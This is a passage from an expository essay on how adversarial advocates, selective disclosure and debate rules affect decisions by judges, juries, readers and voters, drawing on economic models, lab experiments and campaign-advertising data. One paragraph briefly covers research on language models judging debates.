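2. If the plaintiff adds machine 4, the defendant shows machine 4 running. The defendant can then state the true list, which nobody can disprove, so he can be sure of paying no more than 30.
3. If the defendant claims that only machine 1 burned, the plaintiff shows the wreck of machine 2 or 3 and states the true list himself.

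A list of wrecks that is too long must include a working machine, and one that is too short must leave out a wreck. The side hurt by a false list can therefore always disprove it with one exhibit, so a wrong award cannot last. Proving a list entirely correct would take one exhibit per machine, which means five here and a hundred if there were a hundred machines.

A naive judge can follow this rule, because she only has to notice when an exhibit contradicts a list. As in the earlier proof, the two sides must really want different awards.

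The rule works even if the defendant has the last word. If the plaintiff adds machine 4, the defendant can disprove it and claim that nothing burned, so the plaintiff does better to give the true list at the start. This is harsh on a plaintiff who lists machine 4 by mistake. Letting both sides keep answering protects him but makes the hearing longer.

According to *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022), evidence refutes a claim only if nobody could have that evidence, even as part of a larger collection, when the claim is true. Two wrecks do not refute a claim that three machines burned, because somebody with three wrecks could show only two. A working machine 4 does refute the claim that machine 4 burned. Some lies can't be refuted by anyone. For example, if the defendant has never had access to the warehouse and the surviving machines have been sold abroad, the plaintiff can claim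 that all five burned, and the court will believe him.

### Competing experts in the laboratory

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested how 324 university students responded to opposed experts. The students had a minute to answer each mathematics problem, choosing between two possible answers. They won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two students to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Each expert then recommended an answer, and could recommend either the right one or the wrong one. The students knew that one expert gained from their right answers and the other from their wrong ones, but not which was which.

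In theory, students should ignore both experts, and on average those who heard from them did not earn significantly more than students who worked alone. But when both experts told the truth, the chance of a right answer rose by 37 percentage points. The students seem to have assumed that two opponents who agreed must be right. This was a good assumption, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

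The experimenters then fined experts for lying. Fines of $1, $5 and $15 each raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 41 to 45 percentage points. They also raised the chance of a right answer by 50 to 56 points compared with students working alone. The $1 fine worked about as well as the larger ones, even though a hostile expert facing the usual 11 students could win $5.50 by misleading them all.

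Checking statements worked much better when liars were fined. In one version, the experimenters had a 50% chance of checking both statements and replacing any lie with the truth. This hardly changed what the experts said, since a liar lost nothing if he was caught. Adding a $1 fine for lies that were caught raised truth-telling by 41 percentage points.

A second paper, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2009), uses the same experiments to compare students who scored above the median on a standard mathematics test with those who scored below it, and easy problems with hard ones. The table gives estimated earnings per problem in cents.

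| What students heard | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts, $1 fine for any lie | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Experts, $15 fine for any lie | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Experts, even chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Experts, even chance of a check and $1 fine if caught | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
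| Experts who exchanged reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

Opposed experts alone did not help the lower scorers, who earned 7 cents with them and 9 cents without. Fines brought the two groups almost level. Some of the differences between rows are probably noise. For example, it is hard to see why a check with a fine should help more on hard problems than on easy ones, or why doubling that fine to $2 cut earnings on hard problems from 43 cents to 14.

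In the last row, the experts could give reasons and reply to each other up to three times. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so students always heard two conflicting answers. They still did much better than students working alone, because they could often tell which reasons were sound. On hard problems, though, they earned 12 cents, no more than students who heard only the answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect the arguments were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying.

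The experimenters knew the right answer, as courts rarely do, so they could fine every lie. The version with occasional checks and a fine is closer to perjury law. The stakes were also small, and a witness who could win a fortune by lying would not be deterred by the equivalent of a $1 fine.

A similar pattern appears when the judge is a language model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and defend its answers to a weaker model, which judged whether they were right. In some runs, a critic could also dispute the answer. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. In those pairings, the judge nearly always checked the work for itself. In the other two, the judge checked less after hearing the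 critic, and summarised the critic's objection as testimony. One of these judges checked 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The critics in these two pairings were also no better than the judge at spotting errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the lack of improvement was due to weak critics or to less checking. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, treat competitive debate between models as cheap talk and prove that rivalry alone does not guarantee the judge any improvement.

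### Penalties, spot checks and cross-examination

Penalties for lying can make a naive listener's decisions worse if they fall on the wrong advocate. When the advocates' costs of lying are 0.25 and 1, the averaging listener's error is 0.75. Raising the first advocate's cost to 1 removes the error, but raising only the second's increases it, because his lies were offsetting part of his rival's. Adding 0.75 to both costs cuts the error to about 0.11, so a uniform penalty is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which side has the lower cost of lying. Professional bodies that discipline expert witnesses, but not the lawyers or companies who brief them, may be raising the cost for only some of the people who could be lying.

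Spot checks need a penalty behind them, as the students' experts showed. They also work better if an opponent chooses what to check. Suppose an advocate makes ten claims, one of them false, and the court has time to check one. A random check finds the false claim 10 per cent of the time, but an opponent who knows the facts can point to it. If he points to a true claim instead, the check clears it and the court can charge him for the wasted time. This arrangement uses the opponent's knowledge of where the other side's case is weak without requiring anybody to trust him.

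Cross-examination is the traditional way to test claims in court, but the evidence on how well it works is discouraging. The psychologist Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors, reports that cross-examination does not seem to make them better at noticing flaws in a scientific study. Experts hired to oppose a flawed study do identify its flaws, but their testimony appears to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, rather than more sensitive to the quality of the research. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is slightly more positive, reporting that cross-examination and opposing experts sometimes help jurors see flaws.

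General scepticism is a poor substitute for checking, because it counts against sound studies as much as flawed ones. It also gives a side with a weak case a reason to hire an expert just to create doubt. Vaccari's examples of costly lying include lobbying against public health measures with industry-funded research that confuses the evidence. A judge could limit this by requiring an opposing expert to name a specific fault, such as a missing control group, and asking a neutral specialist whether the study has it. The jury would then hear one answer to a narrow question instead of two experts disagreeing about a whole study.

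When nobody could refute a claim if it were false, the decision maker can require proof from whoever makes it, as with the sellers' untested products. If the defendant in the warehouse case has no access to the machines, the court should count only the machines whose wrecks the plaintiff produces. The plaintiff then has to bring three exhibits instead of none.

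## Do opposite selections of evidence cancel out?

One document can settle the size of a repair bill, but not how often a machine fails or how much a drug helps, because those are averages over many findings that vary. Each side can show the true findings that suit it and leave out the rest. In the damages case, the defendant corrected the award by producing the missing refund. Here, the opponent adds just the findings that favor his own side, so the two selections cancel out only if their biases are equally large.

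A naive reader does not correct for either advocate's bias. In the experiments in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is*, many participants treated the average of the evidence they saw as the average of all the evidence.

### A jury that takes each side's evidence for a sample

In Froeb and Kobayashi's model of a civil trial, the fact in dispute is the probability p that a coin lands heads, which both litigants know and the jury does not. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails favour the defendant. Each side can flip the coin as often as it likes at a fixed cost per flip, and shows the jury only the results that help it. The jury starts with a prejudice about p, treats everything it sees as a random sample, and revises its estimate accordingly. According to Botelho, Froeb and Kobayashi worked through examples with several values of p and several prejudices, and the jury's estimate was accurate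 each time.

A simplified version, which ignores luck and allows fractions of a flip, shows why.

1. The jury starts as if it had already seen a few heads and tails. Write H for all the heads it has in mind, including those the plaintiff shows, T for all the tails, and N for H + T. Its estimate of p is H/N.
2. One more head raises the estimate by about T/N², and one more tail lowers it by about H/N².
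3. If a flip costs c, a head costs the plaintiff c/p on average, because he needs 1/p flips to get one. A tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p).
4. Suppose the award is S times the estimate. Each side adds evidence until the last item costs as much as it brings in, so S·T/N² = c/p and S·H/N² = c/(1 − p).
5. Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate H/N equals p.

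The offset works because the side the truth favours can find supporting evidence at lower cost. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, likewise argues that, in trials generally, the party with the stronger case can usually find favourable evidence at lower cost than its opponent.

Suppose p is 0.6, the award is 100 times the estimate and a flip costs 1.2. Then N is 20. If the jury begins as if it had seen one head and one tail, the plaintiff shows 11 heads and the defendant 7 tails, so the estimate is 12/20, or 0.6. If the jury favours the defendant and begins as if it had seen one head and five tails, the plaintiff still shows 11 heads but the defendant shows only 3 tails. The estimate is still 0.6, because the jury's prejudice replaces four tails that the defendant would otherwise have paid to show.

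### When one side produces nothing

Froeb and Kobayashi's result holds only if both litigants choose to produce evidence. If the defendant in the example never appears and the jury starts as if it had already seen one head and one tail, the plaintiff shows about five heads and the jury estimates p at 0.86. If p were 0.2, the jury would still estimate it at about 0.76, so it could hardly tell a strong case from a weak one.

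A litigant may also stay silent because the jury already agrees with him. If the jury begins as if it had seen one head and eleven tails, the defendant gains too little from another tail to justify the cost of producing it. The plaintiff keeps producing heads but stops when the jury's estimate reaches 0.53, so some of the prejudice remains.

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, found that when the parties choose whether to file or defend a case, strong jury prejudice lowers the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants fight. They also found that competition generally does not remove bias when the jury exaggerates the weight of one side's evidence instead of starting out prejudiced. In the coin example, suppose the jury starts with no prejudice but counts every head twice. Both sides' costs are the same as before, so they still show heads and tails in the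 ratio of 3 to 2. The jury reads this as 6 to 2 and estimates 0.75.

For opposite selections to cancel out, the two sides must also have equal stakes. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, study trials that decide liability before damages. A defendant who loses on liability must pay the award plus the cost of arguing about its size, while a plaintiff who wins receives the award minus that cost. If the award is 100 and arguing about its size costs each side 10, the defendant stands to lose 110 and the plaintiff to gain 90. In the coin example, those stakes would lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.55.

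In Daughety and Reinganum's model, each side searches for evidence and presents the best it finds, and the court treats both sides' evidence equally. The outcome can still favour one side, either because it can search more cheaply or because of how the evidence is distributed. If most honest estimates of damages are low and a few are very high, a plaintiff who can afford only a few experts will seldom find one of the high estimates. The court cannot easily correct for this because it does not see how many experts each side consulted.

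Some courts choose between the two sides' accounts of the evidence instead of combining them. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, find that an advocate who offers a more extreme interpretation wins less often but gains more when he wins. On balance, the decisions lean towards the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as the court gets more evidence or gets better at judging which account fits it.

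### Equal numbers or equal room

Often the findings already exist, and the two sides compete for room to present them, such as hearing time or space in a report. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask how an institution should divide that room if it cannot force anyone to disclose. In their model, two opposed advocates each have a separate pool of genuine findings. A naive reader averages the findings they show her, giving more weight to those with more room.

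In the paper's example, one finding in five is 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the reader's estimate to be high and shows only 9s, while the other wants it to be low and shows only 4s. If an editor applies the seemingly fair rule of requiring equal numbers from each side, the reader sees as many 9s as 4s and estimates 6.5.

Now suppose each side has 100 studies and the editor gives every study one slot of equal size. If a side withholds a study, its slot stays empty. The upward side has about twenty 9s and fills 20 slots, while the downward side has about eighty 4s and fills 80. The reader sees 20 nines and 80 fours and estimates 5, which is correct even though one side has presented four times as many studies as the other.

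No advocate in this model needs to know the truth. A finding raises the reader's average if it is above the current average and lowers it if it is below. The upward side therefore shows every finding above the average, the downward side shows every finding below it, and the average depends on what both of them show. It comes to rest at a value c where the two sides pull equally hard:

r × (average amount by which the upward side's findings exceed c) = (1 − r) × (average amount by which the downward side's findings fall short of c).

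Here r is the upward side's share of the total room, and findings on the wrong side of c count as zero. In the example, the upward side has a 9 one time in five and the downward side has a 4 four times in five. With equal shares,

½ × ⅕ × (9 − c) = ½ × ⅘ × (c − 4),

so 9 − c = 4(c − 4), and c = 5.

The same holds for any distribution of findings, however lopsided, if both sides draw from it. Deviations above and below an average always have equal totals, so equal shares balance at the true average. Cao and Sun prove that for any two pools of findings, every equilibrium of this game leads to the same decision if each advocate knows what the other holds. If each knows only his own findings, the decision still approaches the same value as the pools grow.

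### What unequal room does

If one side gets more room, it also becomes more selective. Suppose findings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the truth is 5. The table applies Cao and Sun's formula to this case, with very large pools.

| Upward side's share of the room | Share of its findings it shows | Share the downward side shows | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
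| 75% | 37% | 63% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 9% | 91% | 9.1 |

As the downward side's share shrinks to nothing, the estimate approaches 10. With no opponent, the upward side leaves out any finding that would lower the current average, which raises the average and leads it to leave out still more. Even a small opponent interrupts this process. The estimate falls from nearly 10 to 9.1 when the downward side has 1 per cent of the room, and to 7.5 when it has 10 per cent.

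For the two selections to cancel out, they must also reach the same reader. Suppose a report shows the 20 nines and 80 fours, but one group of readers gives 70 per cent of its attention to the upward side's slots and another gives 70 per cent to the downward side's. The first group estimates 5.8 and the second 4.5, although every finding they saw was true. A reader who gave both sides' slots equal attention would have estimated 5.

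### Letting a side move its unused room

The result depends on each slot belonging to one study. Suppose instead that each side gets half the total room and may fill it with whatever findings it chooses. The upward side then shows only 9s and the downward side shows only 4s, so the reader estimates 6.5. She would also estimate 6.5 if four findings in five were 9s and the truth were 8, which means her decision no longer depends on the truth.

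If each study has a fixed amount of space, a side that withholds a study loses that space, so a rare favourable finding has only a small influence. If a side can instead use that space for its other studies, one favourable finding can have as much influence as eighty. Equal time in a hearing or broadcast lets each side spend all its time on its best evidence, so it resembles the second case, in which the competing sides fail to inform the decision maker.

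Cao and Sun show that when findings can fall anywhere in a fixed range, large pools and movable room lead each side to present only its most extreme finding. Kobayashi and Froeb model an adversarial court that decides from each party's most favourable piece of evidence. These extremes are useful when the range of possible findings shifts with the truth. For example, if findings are always spread evenly within 2 points of the truth, the midpoint between the highest and the lowest is close to the truth. The extremes are useless when any finding from 0 to 10 is possible whatever the truth is.

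The error is small when each side can move only a little of its unused room. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the truth is either 3.3 or 6.7, and the higher value is four times as likely. If each side can move a tenth of its unused room, the typical error is about 0.05, even with the best division of room. If each side can move all of it, the typical error is about 1.3, the same as for a reader who ignores the evidence and always estimates the average of 6.

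### When the two sides hold different kinds of evidence

Equal room can mislead when the two sides' findings vary by different amounts. Suppose the upward side's findings are still 9 one time in five and 4 otherwise, but the downward side's are 6 half the time and 4 half the time. Both pools average 5. With equal room, the balance equation becomes ⅕(9 − c) = ½(c − 4), so the estimate c is 5.4. It is too high because the upward side's favourable findings, though rarer, are much further from the truth. An estimate of 5 would require the editor to give the upward side only 38 per cent of the room.

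The editor could work out the right share only by knowing how each side's evidence behaves, and that share may depend on the fact in dispute. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, the truth is either 4 or 6. The upward side's findings are more scattered when it is 4, and the downward side's when it is 6. The upward side should get 31 per cent of the room if the truth is 4 and 69 per cent if it is 6. Equal room leads to estimates of 4.3 and 5.7, so the reader underestimates the difference between the two cases. If the editor thinks 6 is four times as likely as 4, her best fixed choice is to give the upward side 61 per cent, which leads to estimates of 4.5 and 5.9.

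Dividing the room between the sides also cannot correct for studies that are themselves biased. The model assumes that each side's complete pool of studies would average to the truth. If the upward side designs its studies so that every result is one point too high, it holds 10s and 5s instead of 9s and 4s. If the other side still holds 9s and 4s and both sides get equal room, the estimate rises to 5.2.

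### What selection costs in precision

Even when the two selections offset each other on average, the reader's estimate is less reliable than if she had seen everything, because luck has more influence on a record with fewer findings. Suppose that by luck the upward side has 26 nines among its 100 studies instead of 20, while the downward side has exactly 80 fours. The reader estimates 5.23 from the selected record. She would have estimated 5.15 from the complete record, which includes the 20 nines that the downward side withheld and the 74 fours that the upward side withheld.

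Cao and Sun calculate this loss for two sides with equally large pools of studies, drawn from the same spread of findings, and equal room to present them. If findings fall evenly across a range, the variance of the estimate (the average squared size of its random error) is 25 per cent higher than with complete disclosure, so 125 studies are needed to match the precision of 100 fully disclosed ones. For the 9s and 4s, the same formula gives an increase of 36 per cent. With 100 studies on each side, this raises the typical error from 0.14 to 0.16, which is small compared with the error of 1.5 that equal numbers of 9s and 4s produced.

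### One study counted twice

In these models, the reader never sees the same finding twice. In a real dispute, several allied groups may cite one study, or both sides may discuss it. Suppose there are five studies, one with a result of 9 and four with a result of 4, so the average is again 5. If three groups each cite the 9 and the other side cites each of its four studies once, a naive reader who counts every citation estimates 6.1. If only one group cites the 9 but an opponent repeats it in order to dispute it, she estimates 5.7. If every study were repeated equally often, her estimate would stay at 5, but she would be more confident in it than she should be. Unequal repetition distorts the estimate, and citing a study again costs much less than running a new one.

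People find this error hard to avoid. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a number from several reports. In one version, four computers drew numbers scattered around the true value, and four intermediaries passed them on. Some participants received each computer's number separately. For others, three of the intermediaries first averaged their own computer's number with computer A's, so A's number influenced all four reports.

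In one round, the computers drew 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Three intermediaries each averaged A's 810 with one of the other numbers, so the reports were 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5. These average 442.25, because A's number now had 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25. A participant could recover each original number by doubling the intermediary's report and subtracting 810. The median estimate was 75 among participants who received the separate numbers and 208.5 among those who received the averaged reports.

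Enke and Zimmermann measure the mistake on a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means taking the plain average of the reports. The table shows the median participant's score.

| Version of the experiment | Reports that share a source | Separate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Main task, stakes tripled | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Participants trade in a market | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Four intermediaries, as in the example | 0.39 | 0.00 |
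| Simpler task | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Higher stakes made no noticeable difference, and participants did not improve over the ten rounds. The researchers estimate that, in the main and high-stakes versions, about 14 per cent of participants corrected for repetition almost fully, 69 per cent hardly corrected at all, and the rest were erratic. The last row suggests that people can handle repetition when the structure is easy to see. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that most participants could do the necessary arithmetic, and that directing their attention to the shared source and the independent numbers behind the reports had large effects.

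### Registers, fixed slots and visible gaps

These results suggest keeping a register. Cao and Sun describe a hypothetical panel that lists each side's studies, their owners and the space each study will get before anyone knows the results. Each entry accepts only the authenticated result of its own study, and only once. An owner can still withhold a result, but cannot replace it with a better one, split a favourable study into several entries, or have several allies submit it. Registering more studies does not help a side either, because all its studies share the same total space.

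A register also shows how much is missing, which even a sophisticated reader needs to know. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender who can delete findings and a reader who cannot tell how many there were. It finds that the sender does nearly as well as possible by claiming that things are better than they are and showing a large set of findings that matches the claim. An advocate with 20 nines and 80 fours could delete 60 of the fours and present the rest as a fair sample in which half the results are nines. If a register lists all 100 studies, anyone can see that 60 are missing.

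Somebody must then decide what value to give an empty slot. Suppose a reader who expected 7 before seeing any evidence fills every gap with 7. The upward side shows its 20 nines, the downward side shows its 80 fours, and the other 100 slots count as 7. Her estimate is 6, but it would have been 5 if she had ignored the gaps. Showing empty slots to a naive reader can therefore make her estimate worse.

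An administrator can avoid this by setting a rule in advance that counts each gap against the side that left it. On a scale from 0 to 10, a gap left by the upward side would count as 0 and one left by the downward side as 10. The upward side then gains by showing every finding above 0, and the downward side by showing every finding below 10, so both show almost everything. This rule applies the sceptical rule from Sanchirico's example to each study separately. It restores the precision lost to selection, and the reader only has to take an average.

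The rule penalizes owners for studies that failed or never finished. Suppose the truth is 5 and each side has 100 slots. If 10 of the upward side's studies produced no result, the estimate falls to 4.75. The administrator could reduce this error by removing a study from the register when an independent auditor confirms that it has no result. Without the audit, an owner could falsely claim that an unfavourable study had never finished.

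## What goes unmentioned when several issues bear on one decision?

Most judges, buyers and voters have to weigh several things at once, such as price, safety and upkeep, and each advocate chooses which of them to discuss. Even if every fact the advocates prove is true and relevant, the decision can still be wrong because of attributes that neither side mentioned.

### One argument each

Suppose a judge must choose between options A and B, which differ on three attributes. A is better by 2 points on each of two attributes, and B is better by 3 on the third, so A is better overall by 1. Each option has an advocate who knows all three figures and can prove any of them, but the judge has time for only one argument from each side. A's advocate proves one of A's 2-point advantages, B's advocate proves B's 3-point advantage, and a naive judge picks B. If she allows two arguments each, A's advocate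 proves both of A's advantages, which total 4 points, B's advocate has nothing to add, and she picks A.

The advocates want opposite things, know everything and cannot lie. The proof that a wrong decision cannot last assumes that the advocate it harms can prove the whole true state at once. That assumption fails here because the state consists of three numbers and A's advocate can show only one of them.

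A sophisticated judge would do no better in this case. She knows that each advocate has shown his strongest point, so the hidden attribute lies between 2 in A's favour and 3 in B's. If every value in that range is equally likely, the hidden attribute favours B by half a point on average, so she also picks B, knowing that she will be wrong one time in five. More generally, if each attribute is independent and equally likely to take any value between 5 in A's favour and 5 in B's, and each advocate makes one argument, both kinds of judge pick the worse option one time in eight.

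### Five aspects and room for two arguments

When a listener can hear only a few arguments, the best use of them depends on who speaks and in what order. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects each favour one outcome, and the right outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Two debaters know all five aspects and want opposite outcomes. Each can prove only aspects that favour his own side, and the listener can hear only two arguments in total. She chooses a rule in advance for deciding who has won.

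The table shows how many of the 32 possible combinations of the five aspects lead to the wrong outcome. The first row is a calculation for a naive listener who simply counts arguments, and the others come from the paper.

| Who speaks | How the listener decides | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater proves one aspect | Counts arguments and tosses a coin if they tie | 15 |
| One debater proves two aspects | Any two aspects persuade her | 10 |
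| One debater proves two aspects | Best possible rule | 4 |
| Both prove one aspect at the same moment | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One proves an aspect, then the other replies | Best possible rule | 3 |

A listener who only counts arguments learns almost nothing from hearing both sides, because in 30 of the 32 cases each debater has an aspect in his favour to present and the count is tied at one each. She does better if she listens to one debater and requires him to show two aspects in his favour. She does better still if she accepts only a pair drawn from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or the pair 4 and 5. A debater with at least three aspects in his favour always has such a pair, so he never loses a case he should win. He wins wrongly only in the four cases where he has just two aspects and they form an accepted pair.

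Having the debaters speak at the same time is worse because each has to guess what the other will argue. Under the best rule for simultaneous debate, the aspects form a circle, and the second debater wins only if his aspect is next to the first debater's. Suppose the first holds aspects 1 and 2 and the second holds 3, 4 and 5. The second needs to argue aspect 5 if his opponent argues 1, and aspect 3 if his opponent argues 2. He can't tell which his opponent will choose, so he loses half the time even though he has the better case.

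A debater who replies already knows which aspect his opponent raised. Under the best sequential rule, the second debater can beat aspect 1 only with aspect 2, aspect 2 with 3 or 5, aspect 3 with 4, aspect 4 with 2 or 5, and aspect 5 with 1 or 4. By arguing aspect 1, the first debater therefore claims in effect to hold aspect 2 as well, and if he doesn't, his opponent can win by arguing it. The rule still gives the wrong result in three cases. The first debater wins wrongly when he holds only 1 and 2 or only 3 and 4, and loses wrongly when he holds 1, 3 and 5.

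This rule treats equally good evidence unequally. Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other, so if the first speaker raises one, the second speaker can't win by replying with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein think that real rules have to be simple enough to put into ordinary words, and this requirement changes how the rules rank. If the rule can refer only to whether two aspects belong to the same group, such as cities in the Far East, the best debate with a reply leads to seven mistakes, while the one-speaker rule that requires two aspects from the same group still leads to four.

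People seem to expect listeners to notice which arguments a speaker has skipped. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a dispute about which of two television channels had better programmes. An opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday, and the student could answer with Wednesday's report or Thursday's, which were equally favourable. About 69 per cent of 58 students chose Wednesday, perhaps because skipping it would look like admitting that Wednesday's report favoured the opponent. The groups were small, and the students were choosing what to say rather than judging what they heard.

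### A question that suits neither side

Advocates who oppose each other on one issue can share an interest on another. Suppose a tariff on imported steel is worth 100 million a year to the domestic industry, and a minister must decide whether to keep it and how much of the money should go to wages. The employers and the union fight over the split, and each exposes whatever the other leaves out about profits and pay. Both also know that the tariff costs steel users 160 million a year, while the minister believes it costs them 60 million. She would abolish it if she knew the true figure. The union would rather get 30 million than nothing, and the employers reason the same way, so neither tells her. She therefore keeps the tariff, although she is well informed about how to divide the money.

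Advocates are less likely to stay silent when the benefits are split very unevenly. A union that expected to get nothing from the tariff would lose nothing by revealing the tariff's cost.

The minister could ask what the tariff costs steel users, and either side could prove the answer, but she has to know that the question exists. A planner who consults each expert about an issue in which that expert has no stake, as in the cheap-talk schemes, also needs to know what the issues are. A sophisticated minister who is unaware of the question is no better off, like Botelho's buyer who has never heard of the missing standard.

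Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, notes that the number of attributes in Milgrom and Roberts's model can also be unknown, and that two experts with exactly opposed preferences still reveal everything. In the tariff case, the advocates' preferences are opposed on the split but not on the tariff itself.

Dziuda studies a decision maker who doesn't know how many characteristics matter and hears from a single expert. Suppose a financial adviser shows an investor six points in favour of a fund and one against. The investor can't tell from this whether other points matter too. If only these seven matter, she has heard everything, and 86 per cent of them favour the fund. If 13 matter and the adviser has shown her all the favourable ones, 46 per cent do.

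The point against the fund is also less reassuring than it looks. In Dziuda's model, the adviser may be honest and reveal everything, or a persuader who wants a sale. A persuader shows all the points in his favour and some of those against, because an honest adviser would rarely have nothing negative to report. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for the dBase IV software which admitted that the product cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. A sophisticated investor who knows which way a biased adviser would lean mostly ignores such concessions, because they don't show how many other drawbacks the adviser has hidden. A naive investor counts them as evidence of balance. Dziuda finds that decision makers do better the more familiar they are with the kind of problem, because they have a better idea of how many points to expect.

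### Issues that lose votes

Researchers can count the issues that political candidates raise, because candidates campaign in public. The political scientist William Riker, who studied the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, argued that when one side is winning an issue, the other stops discussing it, and when neither is winning, both drop it. If he was right, voters hear about each issue from one side at most, and nobody supplies what that side leaves out.

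A party may avoid an issue even when it has a helpful fact to share, because talking about an issue can make voters give it more weight. Suppose voters judge two parties on crime, where Red leads by 20 points, and on health, where Blue leads by 10. Crime has 40 per cent of the weight and health has the rest, so Blue trails overall by 2 points (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10). Blue can prove a fact that would cut Red's lead on crime to 16. With the weights unchanged, Blue would then trail by only 0.4. But if arguing about crime raises its weight to one half, Blue will trail by 3, so Blue stays silent. Raising the fact would help Blue only if it cut Red's lead below 14. Red has no reason to mention the fact either, so voters continue to overrate Red on crime.

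A leading candidate can gain by raising the same subject as a rival. In *Dialogue in Political Advertising*, Anderson, Ciliberto and Leyden (2024) model two candidates who each choose one of two themes. If they choose the same theme, their messages cancel out and the race stays where it was, which suits the leader, so the trailing candidate wants a different theme. Each therefore tries to be unpredictable. Suppose the trailing candidate wins 30 per cent of the time when the messages cancel out, and a candidate who alone has the stronger theme wins 60 per cent of the time. The two then choose the same theme in 37.5 per cent of races.

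Anderson and colleagues also analysed 3.9 million television advertisements from US House and Senate races between 2012 and 2020, sorted into seven themes such as economic policy and social issues. To measure overlap, they took the smaller and the larger of the two candidates' spending on each theme, then divided the total of the smaller amounts by the total of the larger amounts. The result is 1 if the candidates spend the same amount as each other on every theme, and 0 if they share no theme or one of them does not advertise.

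| Competitiveness of the race | Races in which both sides advertised | Overlap in those races |
|---|---|---|
| Solid for one party | 12% | 0.18 |
| Likely for one party | 70% | 0.26 |
| Leaning to one party | 89% | 0.30 |
| Toss-up | 96% | 0.34 |
| All races | 29% | 0.26 |

To judge whether 0.26 is low, the researchers randomly divided each candidate's actual budget among the seven themes. Average overlap in these simulations was 0.47, and real overlap was higher than the simulated figure in only about 11 per cent of races. When they compared spending within the same two weeks, real overlap was 0.21, against 0.45 in the simulations. In Virginia's second district in 2014, both candidates spent roughly 15 per cent of their budgets on the theme of government, but never in the same two weeks. Advertisements by outside groups overlapped even less than the candidates' own.

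Low overlap alone doesn't prove Anderson and colleagues' conclusion that candidates deliberately avoid dialogue, because candidates who talked about what they cared about most would also diverge. The measure may also overstate engagement, since the data record which issues an advertisement mentions but not what it says about them. The overlap may matter less to voters than the first column of figures, which shows that in 71 per cent of races at least one side did not advertise on broadcast television.

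In presidential campaigns, by contrast, the two sides usually emphasised similar issues, according to Sigelman and Buell's *Avoidance or Engagement?* (2004), which used a large database of statements by the main candidates and their spokespersons from 1960 to 2000. Ridout, Fowler and Franz's *Understanding the Message(s)* (2025) reports that Kamala Harris and Donald Trump both concentrated their 2024 television advertisements on bread-and-butter issues. *Despite worries to the contrary the evidence suggests that candidates do engage* (2015), an article on a London School of Economics blog, reports that candidates advertise more on an issue when their opponents do, though by only a fraction as much.

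Riker's claim therefore fails as a general law, but a weaker version fits the congressional advertisements. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Both presidential candidates nearly always campaign heavily, and totals for a whole campaign hide differences in timing. The choice of benchmark also matters, because the same overlap can look high compared with Riker's prediction of no overlap and low compared with a random allocation.

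Even when rivals discuss the same issue, voters may learn little. *Rhetorical Convergence and Issue Knowledge in the 2000 Presidential Election* describes how George W. Bush and Al Gore presented their positions in ways that made them hard to tell apart. Gore's positions were more popular, so he tried to make the differences clear, but many voters never realised that they agreed with him. A political scientist writing for LSE (2014) collected the advertisements that presidential candidates aired in 2000 and 2004, and found that people with little interest in politics seemed to get confused when both candidates discussed an issue and were more easily misled by false claims. But in an experiment reported in *Media Primaries*, Scott (2020) found that people who saw little overlap in the issues under discussion more often voted "incorrectly", meaning for a candidate who did not match their own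 preferences. The two findings are compatible if overlap helps voters who follow the argument and confuses those who don't.

### A different argument for each listener

Advocates who know their audience can tell each listener about a different attribute. On Facebook, ski resorts advertise family activities to married users with children, but snowboarding and parties to younger users. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, ask when this harms the listener.

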